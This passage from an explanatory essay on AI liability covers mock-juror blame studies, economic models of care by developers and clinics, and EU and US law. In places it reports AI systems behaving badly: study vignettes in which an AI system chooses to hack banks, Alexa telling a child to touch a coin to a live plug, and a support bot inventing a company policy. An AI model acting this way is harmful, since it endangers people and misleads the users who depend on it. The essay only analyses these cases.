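| The AI system tells a person to make money, and the person chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

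Ratings of causation followed a similar pattern. People mostly blamed whoever chose the crime, but they were harsher on humans. A person who chose to hack banks after a vague instruction scored 94, while an AI system that did the same scored 74. When one side ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, the human received more blame in either role.

Another of their experiments added a developer. In one version, the developer had learned from its own tests that the system could attack banks and released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, it had skipped the tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both versions and judged it about equally harshly. They did not seem to think that failing to look for a problem excuses a developer.

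Adding the developer also lowered the ratings of the user, especially when the user had only asked for money, but barely changed those of the AI system. Describing the AI system as two components, a language model that plans and a tool that acts, had a similar effect. Blame for the user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing in both cases.

### Why the findings differ

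Edmond Awad and colleagues' 2020 paper, *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, seems to contradict several of these results. Participants read about crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a person and a machine had killed a pedestrian. If only one had made an error, they blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. If both had, they blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues warned that juries might therefore do too little about faulty automation.

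Sorting the stories by who did wrong removes much of the conflict. In Carro and Lagnado's second row, the user makes an innocent request and only the AI system misbehaves, so people blame the AI system more. People in Awad's study also blamed the machine more when it alone made an error. When both are at fault, as in the first row and in Awad's cases where both make errors, people blame the human more. Vasquez and McGee were both in that position, since each was looking at a phone while the car failed to stop.

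Other studies compare how much people blame a machine with how much they blame a person who does the same thing in its place, and the results vary with the setting. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado found in 2021 that people blamed automated cars more than human drivers, while Carro and Lagnado cite a healthcare study that found little difference. Summaries of the same study can also differ. Carro and Lagnado describe Stuart and Kneer's 2021 experiment as finding less blame for a robot than for a human, while Nguyen and colleagues describe its results as relatively similar. These studies don't establish how people divide blame when the human and the machine are partners in the same accident.

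Blame also depends on who is available to be blamed. Participants who can blame the AI system often do. A court does not have that option, and in Nguyen and colleagues' second phase, the AI system's share of the blame did not always go to the company. When people can also blame a developer, they shift some of the blame away from the user. The jurors in Miami could blame a company, and they gave it a third of the fault. In the criminal case over Herzberg's death, prosecutors charged only Vasquez, so the court never had to compare her conduct with Uber's. Whether a user becomes a moral crumple zone may therefore depend less on people's instincts about machines than on whom the prosecutor or the victim's lawyer decides to pursue.

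### Physicians who follow or reject AI advice

When jurors decide whether to blame a physician who reviewed AI advice, they know what the system recommended and whether she agreed. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the physician had either accepted or rejected the advice.

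Participants judged the physician less harshly if she gave standard care, and also if she followed the system's advice. When the system recommended the standard dose, accepting the advice lowered her risk of being found liable. When it recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose did not protect her to a comparable degree. Following the system's advice therefore seems to offer some legal protection in itself, and according to the paper, liability law is likely to encourage the use of such tools.

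In a randomised study published in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues had more than 1,300 participants read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. When the AI system had also missed the bleed, 50% sided with the patient, but when the system had flagged it and the radiologist had disagreed, 73% did. For the cancer, the figures were 64% and 79%. When the radiologist had used no AI, the share siding with the patient was in between. Telling participants how often the system raised false alarms clearly helped the radiologist in the brain-bleed case but made less difference in the cancer case.

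These attitudes can make it legally safer for a physician to follow a system she doubts. Suppose she thinks the system's advice carries a 10% chance of harming the patient and her own plan an 8% chance. Suppose also that after a bad outcome jurors would hold her liable half the time if she had followed the system and 73% of the time if she had gone against it, as in the brain-bleed case. Her chances of ending up liable are

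- following the system: 10% × 50% = 5%
- overriding it: 8% × 73% = 5.8%

If she cares only about liability, she follows the system, although her own plan is better for the patient. She would override it only if she believed her plan's risk was below about 6.8%. The borrowed percentages are only a rough guide, because Bernstein's participants judged a missed diagnosis, not a treatment decision. Most injured patients never sue, and when they do, an employer or insurer often pays.

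The incentive is stronger when the system flags something. If she accepts a false alarm, the patient may have an unnecessary scan, which rarely leads to a large lawsuit. If she dismisses a correct flag, there is a record that she overruled it. So she has a reason to accept nearly every flag, even those she thinks are mistaken.

This does not always hurt patients. Like Dell'Acqua's recruiters, a physician with poor judgment may do better by deferring. It hurts them when the physician has information that the system lacks, such as the patient's symptoms or the age of the scanner, because the threat of a lawsuit discourages her from using it.

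### What misplaced blame does to care

Blaming a reviewer makes her more careful only if her taking more care would prevent the harm. More care might have prevented it in Vasquez's case. A physician with two minutes per scan cannot look much harder, so she protects herself in other ways, such as agreeing with the system or writing longer notes. If she stops overriding it, the developer and the clinic also lose the disagreements that would have shown them where the system fails.

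The clinic's incentives depend on the form the blame takes. If the clinic has to pay damages for its physician's mistake, it has a reason to relax the two-minute limit it set for her. A criminal conviction or professional sanction falls on the physician alone, so a clinic that expects only these penalties can treat the reviewer as a cheap substitute for better equipment or testing.

Uber made changes even though prosecutors did not charge it. When it resumed road tests in late 2018, it put two employees in each car and left Volvo's emergency braking on. Arizona had suspended its testing after the crash and the publicity had been terrible, so the company had strong reasons to act regardless of who would be convicted. Smaller failures, such as a tumour that one clinic misses, seldom attract that kind of attention.

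In the clinic example, testing would cost the developer $2,500 and remove $4,000 of expected harm. If the developer bears a third of the fault, as Tesla did in the Miami verdict, testing saves it only about $1,300 in expected damages, so it does not test. If jurors put 90% of the fault on the physician and her clinic, testing saves it $400. Punitive damages can make up the difference, as they did in Miami, but only if a case reaches a verdict. According to Fortune (2025), many similar cases against Tesla were dismissed or settled before trial, and Tesla had turned down an offer to settle the Miami case for $60 million.

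Blame can also fall too heavily on the developer. A manufacturers' association told the appeals court that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that such liability gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). The lawyers have the better argument where the company could have prevented the recklessness cheaply, for instance by disabling Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. The manufacturers have a point about carelessness that no reasonable design would have stopped, because making the company pay for it raises the price of the car without making anyone safer.

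Users and victims can sometimes take care too. The neighbour in the server story could have backed up his files, and giving him some of the fault encourages people like him to do so. But the clinic's patient can do nothing about the scanner, the software or the physician's schedule. Any fault that jurors assign to her lowers what the developer and the clinic expect to pay without encouraging any useful care on her part.

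## How liability rules change the care each party takes

The developer and the clinic decide how much care to take before a jury divides the blame, so their choices depend on what they expect to pay. In the clinic example, a missed tumour does $100,000 of harm, and testing by the developer and checking by the clinic cost $2,500 each. The chance of harm is 10% if neither party takes care, 6% if one does and 2% if both do. Assume for now that every injured patient can prove her case and that both parties can pay whatever they owe.

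### Three rules for the same missed tumour

Testing lowers the expected loss by $4,000 and costs the developer $2,500. If strict liability splits every loss equally between the developer and the clinic, the developer saves only $2,000 by testing, so it doesn't test. For the same reason, the clinic doesn't check, and each party makes this choice whatever it expects the other to do.

If the law puts the whole loss on one party, that party takes care because spending $2,500 saves it $4,000. The other party pays nothing for a missed tumour, so it does nothing to prevent one.

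Suppose courts apply a negligence rule that requires the developer to test and the clinic to check. A developer that tests owes nothing. If it skips the $2,500 test while the clinic checks, it alone is careless and owes the full $100,000 in 6% of cases, or $6,000 on average, so it tests. The clinic faces the same choice. If both were careless, each would owe $5,000 on average, and either could avoid that by spending $2,500 on care.

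| Rule | Who takes care | Total expected cost | Who bears the remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, split equally | Neither | $10,000 | Developer and clinic |
| Strict liability on one party | That party | $8,500 | That party |
| Negligence, with testing and checking both required | Both | $7,000 | Patient |

Negligence gives the lowest total cost, but a patient whose tumour goes unnoticed despite the testing and checking gets no compensation.

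### Why no split of the loss works

Suppose the loss is $100,000, and testing costs the developer $2,500 and lowers the chance of the loss by four percentage points. The developer tests only if it bears at least 62.5% of the loss, because lowering the chance of losing $62,500 by four percentage points is worth $2,500. The clinic must also bear at least 62.5% before checking is worth its cost. They cannot both bear that much of one loss, so no way of dividing it gives both a financial reason to take care.

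This is an example of a general result from *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982). When people produce something together and others can see the total output but not each person's effort, no rule for dividing exactly what the team produces can get the efficient amount of effort from everybody. Border (2004) sets out the proof in *Moral hazard in teams*. Suppose one member slacks a little and output drops by a dollar. Nobody knows who slacked, so to deter all of them, each member's pay must drop by at least what slacking would have saved that member. At the efficient level of effort, that saving is about a dollar each. In a team of five, total pay would have to drop by about five dollars, but if pay always adds up to output, it can drop by only one.

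Holmstrom's remedy is to bring in someone outside the team, so that the members' payments need not add up to the team's output. An owner can withhold everyone's bonus when output falls short, which a partnership cannot do if it distributes all its income among the partners. In the clinic example, the developer and the clinic would each have to pay at least $62,500 for a missed tumour, a total of $125,000 for a $100,000 loss. The extra $25,000 could go to the patient as punitive damages or to the state as a fine.

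A negligence rule avoids the problem because the court considers each party's care as well as the harm. It can make a careless party pay for the whole loss and a careful party pay nothing. Shavell credits this result for cases with several injurers to William Landes and Richard Posner, who published it in 1980.

Under a negligence rule, a court can judge only the care it can observe. Shavell's example of care it cannot observe is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A court can read the developer's test reports and find out how many minutes the clinic allowed per scan, but it can hardly tell how closely the physician looked. If a party bears enough of the loss, strict liability encourages this unobserved care too, because the party pays for a bad result regardless of what the court can observe.

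### Care and the amount of activity

A clinic that uses an AI system carefully can still use it too much. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, explains this kind of problem with drivers who always drive as carefully as the law requires. Under negligence, they owe nothing when they hit a pedestrian, so they take even trips they barely value, although every mile adds some danger. Under strict liability, they pay for every accident, so they drive only when the trip is worth more to them than the expected harm. The same effect reaches businesses through prices. Careful taxi drivers who owe nothing for accidents can charge fares that leave out the harm to pedestrians, so people take too many taxis.

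Suppose one organisation builds and runs a scan-reading system and is considering opening another site. Testing and checking there would cost $5,000 and leave $2,000 of expected harm, and the site would earn $6,000 before these costs. Under negligence, the organisation would gain $1,000 by opening the site, while patients would bear the $2,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, it would also have to pay for that harm and would lose $1,000, so it would not open the site, which is the better outcome for the organisation and patients combined.

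The argument assumes that the organisation's earnings reflect all the good the site does. If the site would find tumours in people who would otherwise go unscanned, but its fees reflect little of that benefit, strict liability could keep a valuable site closed.

It is harder to design a liability rule when victims also choose how much to expose themselves to harm. Drivers drive the right amount only if they bear all the accident losses, and pedestrians walk the right amount only if pedestrians bear them all. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on the harm and on how careful each side was can achieve both. *Loss-Sharing between Nonnegligent Parties* (Dari-Mattiacci, Lovat and Parisi, 2014) explores rules that split the loss when both sides were careful. The clinic's patients have little choice about how many scans they need, so limiting the clinic's activity matters more than limiting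 theirs.

American courts apply strict liability to dangerous activities only if they are uncommon. Shavell (2018) calls this a serious policy mistake because it exempts every common dangerous activity from strict liability. Under this rule, an AI system that qualified when new could stop qualifying once every hospital had one.

### Liability on the cheapest avoider

If testing alone lowered the chance of harm to 2% and checking did not lower it further, making the developer, as the least-cost avoider, pay for the whole loss would give the ideal result, a total cost of $4,500. With the original figures, the same rule costs $1,500 more than having both parties take care.

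*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* accepts the cheapest-avoider principle but adds that a party who could help prevent harm has an incentive to invest too little in care if it faces no liability. It argues that existing law creates this problem for AI agents, because the supervisor who approves the last step faces liability while the designer of the faulty memory component does not.

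Liability should not depend on who controlled the system. If it did, *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns, operators could avoid liability by failing to control their systems. For example, a clinic liable only when a physician had reviewed the scan would have a reason to stop reviewing scans.

### Parties that cannot pay and harms that nobody can prove

A party is judgment-proof if its assets are too small to pay for the harm it may cause. Shavell's 1986 article *The Judgment Proof Problem* is one of the first analyses of how this weakens incentives to take care. A developer with $50,000 can lose no more than that. If it alone bears strict liability, testing reduces its expected loss by 4% of $50,000, or $2,000. This is less than the test costs, so it skips the test. Under negligence, skipping the test exposes it to a 6% chance of losing all $50,000, an expected loss of $3,000. This is more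 than the test costs, so it still tests.

Weak evidence has the same effect. If patients can prove half of their cases, sole strict liability makes testing worth $2,000 to the developer, and negligence makes it worth $3,000.

| Rule | Developer has only $50,000 | Patients prove 50% of cases | Patients prove 40% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability on the developer | Neither takes care | Neither takes care | Neither takes care |
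| Negligence | Both take care | Both take care | Neither takes care |

Negligence holds up better because taking care removes the developer's entire liability. Under strict liability on the developer alone, the clinic does not check, so testing only lowers the chance of a missed tumour from 10% to 6%, and the developer remains liable for the tumours still missed. But at 40%, the expected cost of carelessness under negligence is $2,400, slightly less than the cost of the test. The 50% result is also fragile, because if the developer and the clinic each expect the other to be careless, each expects to pay $2,500, exactly the cost of taking care, and neither has a reason to change.

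The calculation also depends on how courts treat causation. Of every six tumours missed after a developer skips testing, two would have been missed anyway. Shavell explains that courts traditionally hold a defendant fully liable if it more likely than not caused the harm. The probability that skipping the test caused any given miss is four in six, so the developer pays for all six. Some courts instead hold defendants liable in proportion to the probability that they caused the harm. The developer would then pay two-thirds of each loss, so skipping the test would cost it $4,000 instead of $6,000. It would test only if patients could prove at least 62.5% of their cases, the same threshold as under strict liability.

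The table also assumes that patients win equally often under both rules, which favors negligence in the comparison, because a patient suing for negligence has to show what the defendant should have done differently. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the complexity of AI can make this too unclear to prove. American courts faced a similar difficulty with factory-made goods in the mid-twentieth century and responded with strict product liability, although they have since drifted back towards negligence for faulty designs and warnings. Suppose a patient can prove 70% of cases under strict liability but only 40% under negligence. Strict liability on the developer then makes testing worth $2,800 to the developer, so it tests, while under negligence no one takes care.

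Courts can also raise the damages. Shavell's formula divides the harm by the chance that the injurer has to pay. If patients prove 40% of cases, each successful claim for a $100,000 harm should bring $250,000, so that expected liability equals the harm. However, higher damages don't change the incentives of a developer that has only $50,000 to pay them with, and they bankrupt more defendants.

### Collecting from whoever can pay

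Joint and several liability lets the patient collect the whole award from any liable party, which can then try to recover the others' shares. If both parties are solvent, the clinic recovers half of what it pays, and neither party takes care under strict liability with an equal split, as before. If the developer has only $20,000, the clinic pays $80,000. Checking then saves it $3,200, so it checks. Without joint and several liability, the clinic would owe only $50,000 and would not check. The rule therefore makes the clinic more careful when the developer is close to bankruptcy, and also gives it a reason to buy from a developer that can pay its share.

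Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Valerie Hans that found no support for a simple version of the common complaint that this rule encourages juries to blame whoever is rich.

Proof is harder when the chain of parties behind an AI system is long. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes a harm involving a data supplier, a base-model developer, a company that adapted the model, an operator and a user, where it is hard to prove how much each contributed. The paper recommends borrowing from US rules for toxic waste cleanup, under which each contributor is liable for its share and has to produce the evidence if it disputes that share. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, suggest presuming that everyone in the chain is liable unless they can prove they owed no duty of care.

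Reversing the burden of proof makes sense because the companies usually hold the evidence. If a patient must show what the system did to win, a developer that keeps no logs lowers her chance of winning and saves the cost of storage. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that missing evidence is not neutral when the developer or operator controlled the logging. When the developer bears the burden instead, keeping records protects it. But a small supplier may have to pay for harm it did not cause because it cannot afford to prove otherwise. Custers and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal may discourage innovation.

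### Liability models for robots and AI

Shavell's *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) adapts these models to roads on which every car drives itself and the people inside have no control. When two cars collide, splitting the loss between the parties responsible for them would give each too little incentive to prevent accidents. Shavell proposes strict liability with damages paid to the state, so that each party can be charged the full loss without the victims collecting twice. In his model, this rule gives the right incentives for both safety and the number of trips, and courts do not have to decide whether the software met a standard of care. Victims would have to rely on their own insurance.

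Charging the developer and the clinic $100,000 each would also make both take care, but it would keep some useful sites closed. The developer and the clinic provide one service together, unlike colliding cars, which are on separate trips. The $2,000 of expected harm would therefore be counted twice in the cost of that service, raising it from its true level of $7,000 to $9,000, and a site worth $8,000 would stay closed.

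Alice Guerra, Francesco Parisi and Daniel Pi propose a different rule, manufacturer residual liability, in *Liability for Robots II* (2022). Operators and victims pay for accidents that result from their own negligence, and the manufacturer pays for all the rest. In their model, operators take care to avoid liability, and manufacturers invest in safety because they pay for the remaining accidents. The price of a robot includes the cost of those accidents, so unsafe robots become expensive and operators don't overuse them.

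This rule works very well in the clinic example. The clinic checks because it then owes nothing. The developer has to pay for every remaining missed tumour, so it tests, which saves it $4,000. The total cost is $7,000, as under negligence, but the patient gets compensation and the court has to judge only the clinic's care. If patients can prove only 40% of their cases, the developer stops testing but the clinic still checks, because careless checking without the test would carry a 10% chance of harm and cost the clinic an average of $4,000 in compensation.

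The developer's best defence under this rule is to blame the clinic. If it could persuade courts in more than 37.5% of cases that a careful clinic had been careless, testing would save it less than $2,500 and it would stop testing. The mock-juror studies suggest that this is a real danger, at least when a physician has overruled the system. Conversely, if the clinic alters the system after buying it, the developer could be blamed for the clinic's changes. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* proposes reducing the developer's liability when a company further down the supply chain removes the safeguards.

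Newer economic models examine which companies in the AI supply chain take care. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that rents its AI system to several competing firms. The provider is not liable for accidents and its reputation does not suffer from them, so only the firms bear the costs of unsafe behaviour. They can do extra safety training themselves or pay the provider to do it. The clinic example shows why such payments might work. If the clinic bore the whole loss, a test would be worth $4,000 to it, so it could pay the developer $3,000 to run one. It would need a way to confirm that the developer ran the test, and if many clinics used the same system, each would prefer that another paid.

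*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), by Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it and shares the revenue. A weak safety requirement on the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than no requirement at all, because the general-purpose company can leave more of the safety work to the specialist, which now has to do it. Stronger requirements in the right place can benefit both companies. The model is about regulation, but a court that demands little from operators and nothing from developers might cause the same problem.

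*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models AI agents that operate a person's online accounts. A user, an agent provider and a platform each invest before they bargain over the gains. If users have an unconditional right to let agents in, the provider invests too little in safety because part of the harm falls on the platform and on other people. Users and providers invest too little in making agents useful if the platform can veto access. Zhang and Xu prefer to guarantee access only to agents that pass a safety certification. Their simulations use assumed values, so they illustrate the argument but do not estimate the size of either effect.

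### Punitive damages for harms too large to compensate

An AI accident that killed millions of people would bankrupt any company, and there might be no court left to hear the claims. This is an extreme case of the judgment-proof problem. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that the developer can pay for, the court should add punitive damages for the larger catastrophe that the same conduct risked.

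Suppose a company's AI system causes one accident a year that does $1 million of damage. It also has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, far more than the company could pay. The expected loss from that risk is $10 million a year. A safety measure that costs $3 million a year would halve both risks, which is worth $5.5 million a year to society. If the company pays only ordinary damages, the measure saves it about $500,000 a year, so it doesn't adopt the measure. If the court adds $10 million of punitive damages to each small accident, the measure saves the company $5.5 million a year, and the company adopts it.

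Weil's proposal resembles Shavell's argument for higher damages when injurers often escape liability. A company that causes a catastrophe never pays most of the damages, so under Weil's proposal courts would collect money from it before a catastrophe happens. Shavell thinks punitive damages are harmful in most other cases because they make people too cautious.

One objection is that companies might prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. In the example, the company would buy a $3 million filter that stops only the small accidents, because it would save the company $11 million a year. Society would gain $1 million but lose the small accidents as warning signs. Weil accepts that this could happen. He proposes awarding punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective way to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. An accident that a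 simple filter could have stopped would then bring no punitive damages. This fixes the bad incentive but narrows the proposal, because the law can then address a catastrophic risk only through smaller accidents with the same cause.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) questions whether courts could find many such accidents. It also argues that the damages might violate constitutional due process and that the signal to companies would be too noisy to show them what to fix. It recommends a government programme that covers the extreme risks and charges each developer according to the risk it creates. Either scheme requires an estimate of the chance of an event that has never happened, and a small change in that estimate can multiply the amount a developer owes. If the chance in the example were one in 100,000, the right punitive award would be $1 million, and the safety measure would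 no longer be worth buying.

Weil also wants strict liability for frontier AI, the most capable systems. In *Your AI Breaks It?* he compares developing it to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which already carry strict liability. By February 2026, according to Harvard College (2026), his framework also included compulsory liability insurance, with coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability addresses the central problem directly, because it makes developers pay for the risks they impose on others. The disagreement is partly about whether courts can act in time, since people can sue only after an accident.

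### Evidence that liability changes behaviour

Some of the best evidence on judgment-proof companies comes from pollution. In 1998 the United States Supreme Court made it harder to charge parent companies for cleaning up after their subsidiaries. Pat Akey and Ian Appel compared affected subsidiaries with others in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) and found that toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at the affected ones. The companies appear to have invested less in pollution control and not to have produced more. This drop in care is what the model predicts when a party stands to lose less.

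Companies can also limit how much they could lose if they are held liable. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), found that the number of small companies in hazardous industries grew as liability for long-term harm increased. An AI developer could similarly put its riskiest product into a subsidiary with few assets.

The evidence from car accidents is mixed. Several American states restricted lawsuits between drivers and had each driver's own insurer pay instead. J. David Cummins, Richard Phillips and Mary Weiss found in 2001 that these states had more fatal accidents, but a RAND study by David Loughran that year found no significant effect. Liability may add little to drivers' care because they already fear injury and prosecution, so these results are a poor guide to how it would affect a software developer that faces neither. Shavell also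 warns that lawsuits use up about a dollar or more in legal and administrative expenses for every dollar that victims receive.

Liability can make people too careful. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found that hospital spending on elderly heart patients fell by 5% to 9% in states that directly limited malpractice liability, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Some of the treatment physicians ordered under the threat of lawsuits therefore seems to have done patients little good.

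Liability can encourage or discourage innovation. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that companies spent more on research as their liability costs rose from low levels, but spent less once those costs became very high. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) that laws limiting health-care providers' liability were followed by fewer patents for medical devices, perhaps because physicians who fear lawsuits less are less willing to pay for safer equipment.

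Their later paper, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), shows the opposite effect. Around 1990 the maker of a jaw implant went bankrupt after its product failed, and injured patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon in the implant. Several large suppliers then stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants, because that market was tiny for them and the legal risk was large. Patents for implants fell sharply compared with those for other medical devices, while the suppliers' patenting of polymers did not change significantly.

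There is no comparable study of AI companies, partly because courts have seldom held them liable. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes several early failures. Amazon blocked dangerous suggestions by Alexa after the assistant told a child to touch a coin to a live plug. A car dealership shut down a chatbot that had agreed to sell a $70,000 vehicle for a dollar. Cursor, which makes programming software, apologised and gave refunds after its support bot invented a policy. Publicity was enough to make all three companies act without a court judgment, but their mistakes were embarrassing and easy to see.

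The implant case is a warning against putting too much liability on companies early in the AI supply chain. A company that sells a general-purpose model to millions of customers may earn very little from hospitals. If it expected to pay for every missed tumour whenever the maker of the scan-reading software went bankrupt, it might do as the Teflon suppliers did and refuse to sell to medical companies. Doctors would then miss tumours that the software would have found. A rule that made the company liable only for its own carelessness would give it less reason to leave, but injured patients would have to prove what it did wrong.

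## How current law divides liability between developers, operators and users

No country has adopted any one of these liability rules for all AI. A patient whose tumour was missed has to rely on general product liability and negligence law, plus a few recent statutes on software or AI. Whom she can collect damages from depends a good deal on where she lives.

### Defective software in the European Union

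*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers pay for injuries that their defective products cause, whether or not they were careless. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. (The original text gave 9 December, and the EU corrected it in May 2026.) Older products stay under a 1985 directive that does not mention software, so for some years the rules for an AI system that reads medical scans will depend on when it reached the market.

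The new directive lists software as a product, and a recital treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024). Software is defective if it lacks the safety that people can rightly expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the uses the developer could reasonably foresee, the system's ability to keep learning after the sale and, for a product whose purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to prevent it. If the developer sells to clinics with old scanners but never tests its system on their images, a patient whose tumour the system misses has a strong argument that it is defective. Her argument is much weaker if the developer tested thoroughly and stated the error rate. In practice the rule may therefore work much like negligence does in the clinic example, with careful developers paying little and patients bearing most of the harm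 that remains.

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. Software developers lose that defence while the product is within their control, and being able to supply updates counts as control. The developer is liable for the harm if an update makes the system worse on old scanners, or if it fails to issue an update that safety requires. It therefore has a reason to keep monitoring how the system performs in clinics. It also has a slight reason to sell software it cannot update, though few clinics would want to buy it.

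The directive provides a defence for the kind of unforeseeable machine Matthias described. A developer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either at the time of sale or while the developer still controlled the product. The test is what anyone could have discovered, so the defence fails if an ordinary trial would have revealed the problem with old scanners. Member states may withhold the defence for particular categories of product if the public interest justifies it.

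### Proving a defect

A patient who sues a software company starts with almost none of the evidence. Under the directive, once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court orders the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets, and it can require the developer to present technical material in an understandable form.

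The court presumes that the product is defective if the developer fails to disclose, or if the patient shows that the system breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm or that it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused her injury if that kind of defect typically causes that kind of injury. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

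These rules can lead the developer to test. In the clinic example, the developer skips the $2,500 test even under a negligence rule if patients can prove only 40% of their cases. If the presumptions raised that share to 70% (an invented figure), skipping the test would cost the developer an expected $4,200, so it would test.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would be natural safety rules for a patient to cite, but they have been postponed, and until they take effect she has to find a breach of the older device rules. The developer can also disclose only the records it has. If it never logged how its system performed, the patient may have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty of proof, and courts will have to decide how far the missing logs count in her favour.

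### When the developer is not the only one at fault

If two companies are liable under the directive, the patient can collect the full award from either. If the clinic's carelessness also contributed, the developer still owes her the full amount and has to recover the clinic's share under national law. Only her own fault, or that of someone she is responsible for, can reduce the award. A contract cannot reduce what the developer owes her, but a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree not to recover losses from that company. This protects start-ups from ruin but also weakens their incentive to test.

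If the developer is outside the EU, the directive also lets the patient sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative or, if there is neither, the company that handled the warehousing and dispatch. A distributor becomes liable if it cannot name someone responsible in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the patient's request. However, the directive does not require developers to carry insurance or hold capital, so developers who cannot pay damages remain a problem. Member states may, but need not, compensate victims of insolvent companies through special schemes.

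A clinic that only uses the system is not liable under the directive. It becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the system, for example by retraining it on the clinic's own images, and puts the modified system into service. Where product safety rules set no other threshold, a change is substantial only if the developer's risk assessment did not foresee it and it increases or alters the hazard. Clinics can therefore make harmless improvements without taking on the developer's liability, but a cautious clinic may still avoid retraining the system because a court might consider the change substantial.

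Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to property or data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for work. A company whose accounts an AI agent deletes therefore cannot claim, and neither can an applicant whom a hiring system unfairly rejects.

### The AI Liability Directive that the EU withdrew

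The European Commission proposed a companion law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault, including claims against operators and claims for losses that the product rules don't cover. In early 2025 the Commission announced that it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew the proposal that October.

The proposal would have let courts order developers and operators of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. It would also have made causation easier for victims to prove, but it would not have made anyone strictly liable. If a victim showed that the defendant had breached a duty of care and that the breach had probably influenced the system's output, the court would have presumed that it had. A victim suing the operator of a high-risk system would have had to show, for instance, that the operator ignored the monitoring instructions or fed the system unsuitable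 data, such as images from a scanner that the instructions excluded.

The proposal would have done little for the patient in the original clinic example. Its recitals excluded cases where the system only advises and a person makes the decision, on the theory that tracing harm to a human decision is no harder than usual. Losing the proposal matters more for systems that act alone. Suppose the clinic lets the system report normal scans without a physician and could spend its $2,500 on audits instead, with the same effect on risk. The product directive gets the developer to test. If patients can prove only 40% of their claims against the clinic, skipping the audits costs the clinic an expected $2,400, which is less than the audits cost, so it skips them. The total expected cost is then $8,500 instead of $7,000. A presumption that helped patients win even 45% of those claims would have been enough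 to make the clinic audit. National courts can still ease the burden of proof, but clinics in different member states may then face quite different pressure.

### State laws and a federal bill in the United States

Liability for AI in the United States comes mostly from state law. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author, calls it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

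The statute is simple, but it is unclear how powerful it is. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The developer of the scan-reading system cannot tell a jury that the system acted by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the error or that the clinic should have replaced its scanner. The patient still has to prove carelessness or a defect. The statute mainly stops companies from gaining an extra defence by making their systems more autonomous, which was the worry about owners who disown their agents. It also applies to users, so the physician cannot argue that the system acted by itself either.

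Colorado has written rules for dividing liability, but only for unlawful discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the state's 2024 AI act and applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (DWT, 2026). If an employer's hiring software unlawfully screens out older applicants, the court divides the fault between the developer and the employer according to how much each contributed to the violation. The developer is liable only if its software materially influenced the decision and the employer used it in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or agreed to.

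This division gives better incentives than a fixed split, for the same reason that the negligence rule does in the clinic example. The developer can also limit its liability by describing fewer uses. This helps if employers get honest instructions as a result. It would be harmful if the manual ruled out uses that the sales team promised, but the statute counts uses described in advertising as well as in documentation.

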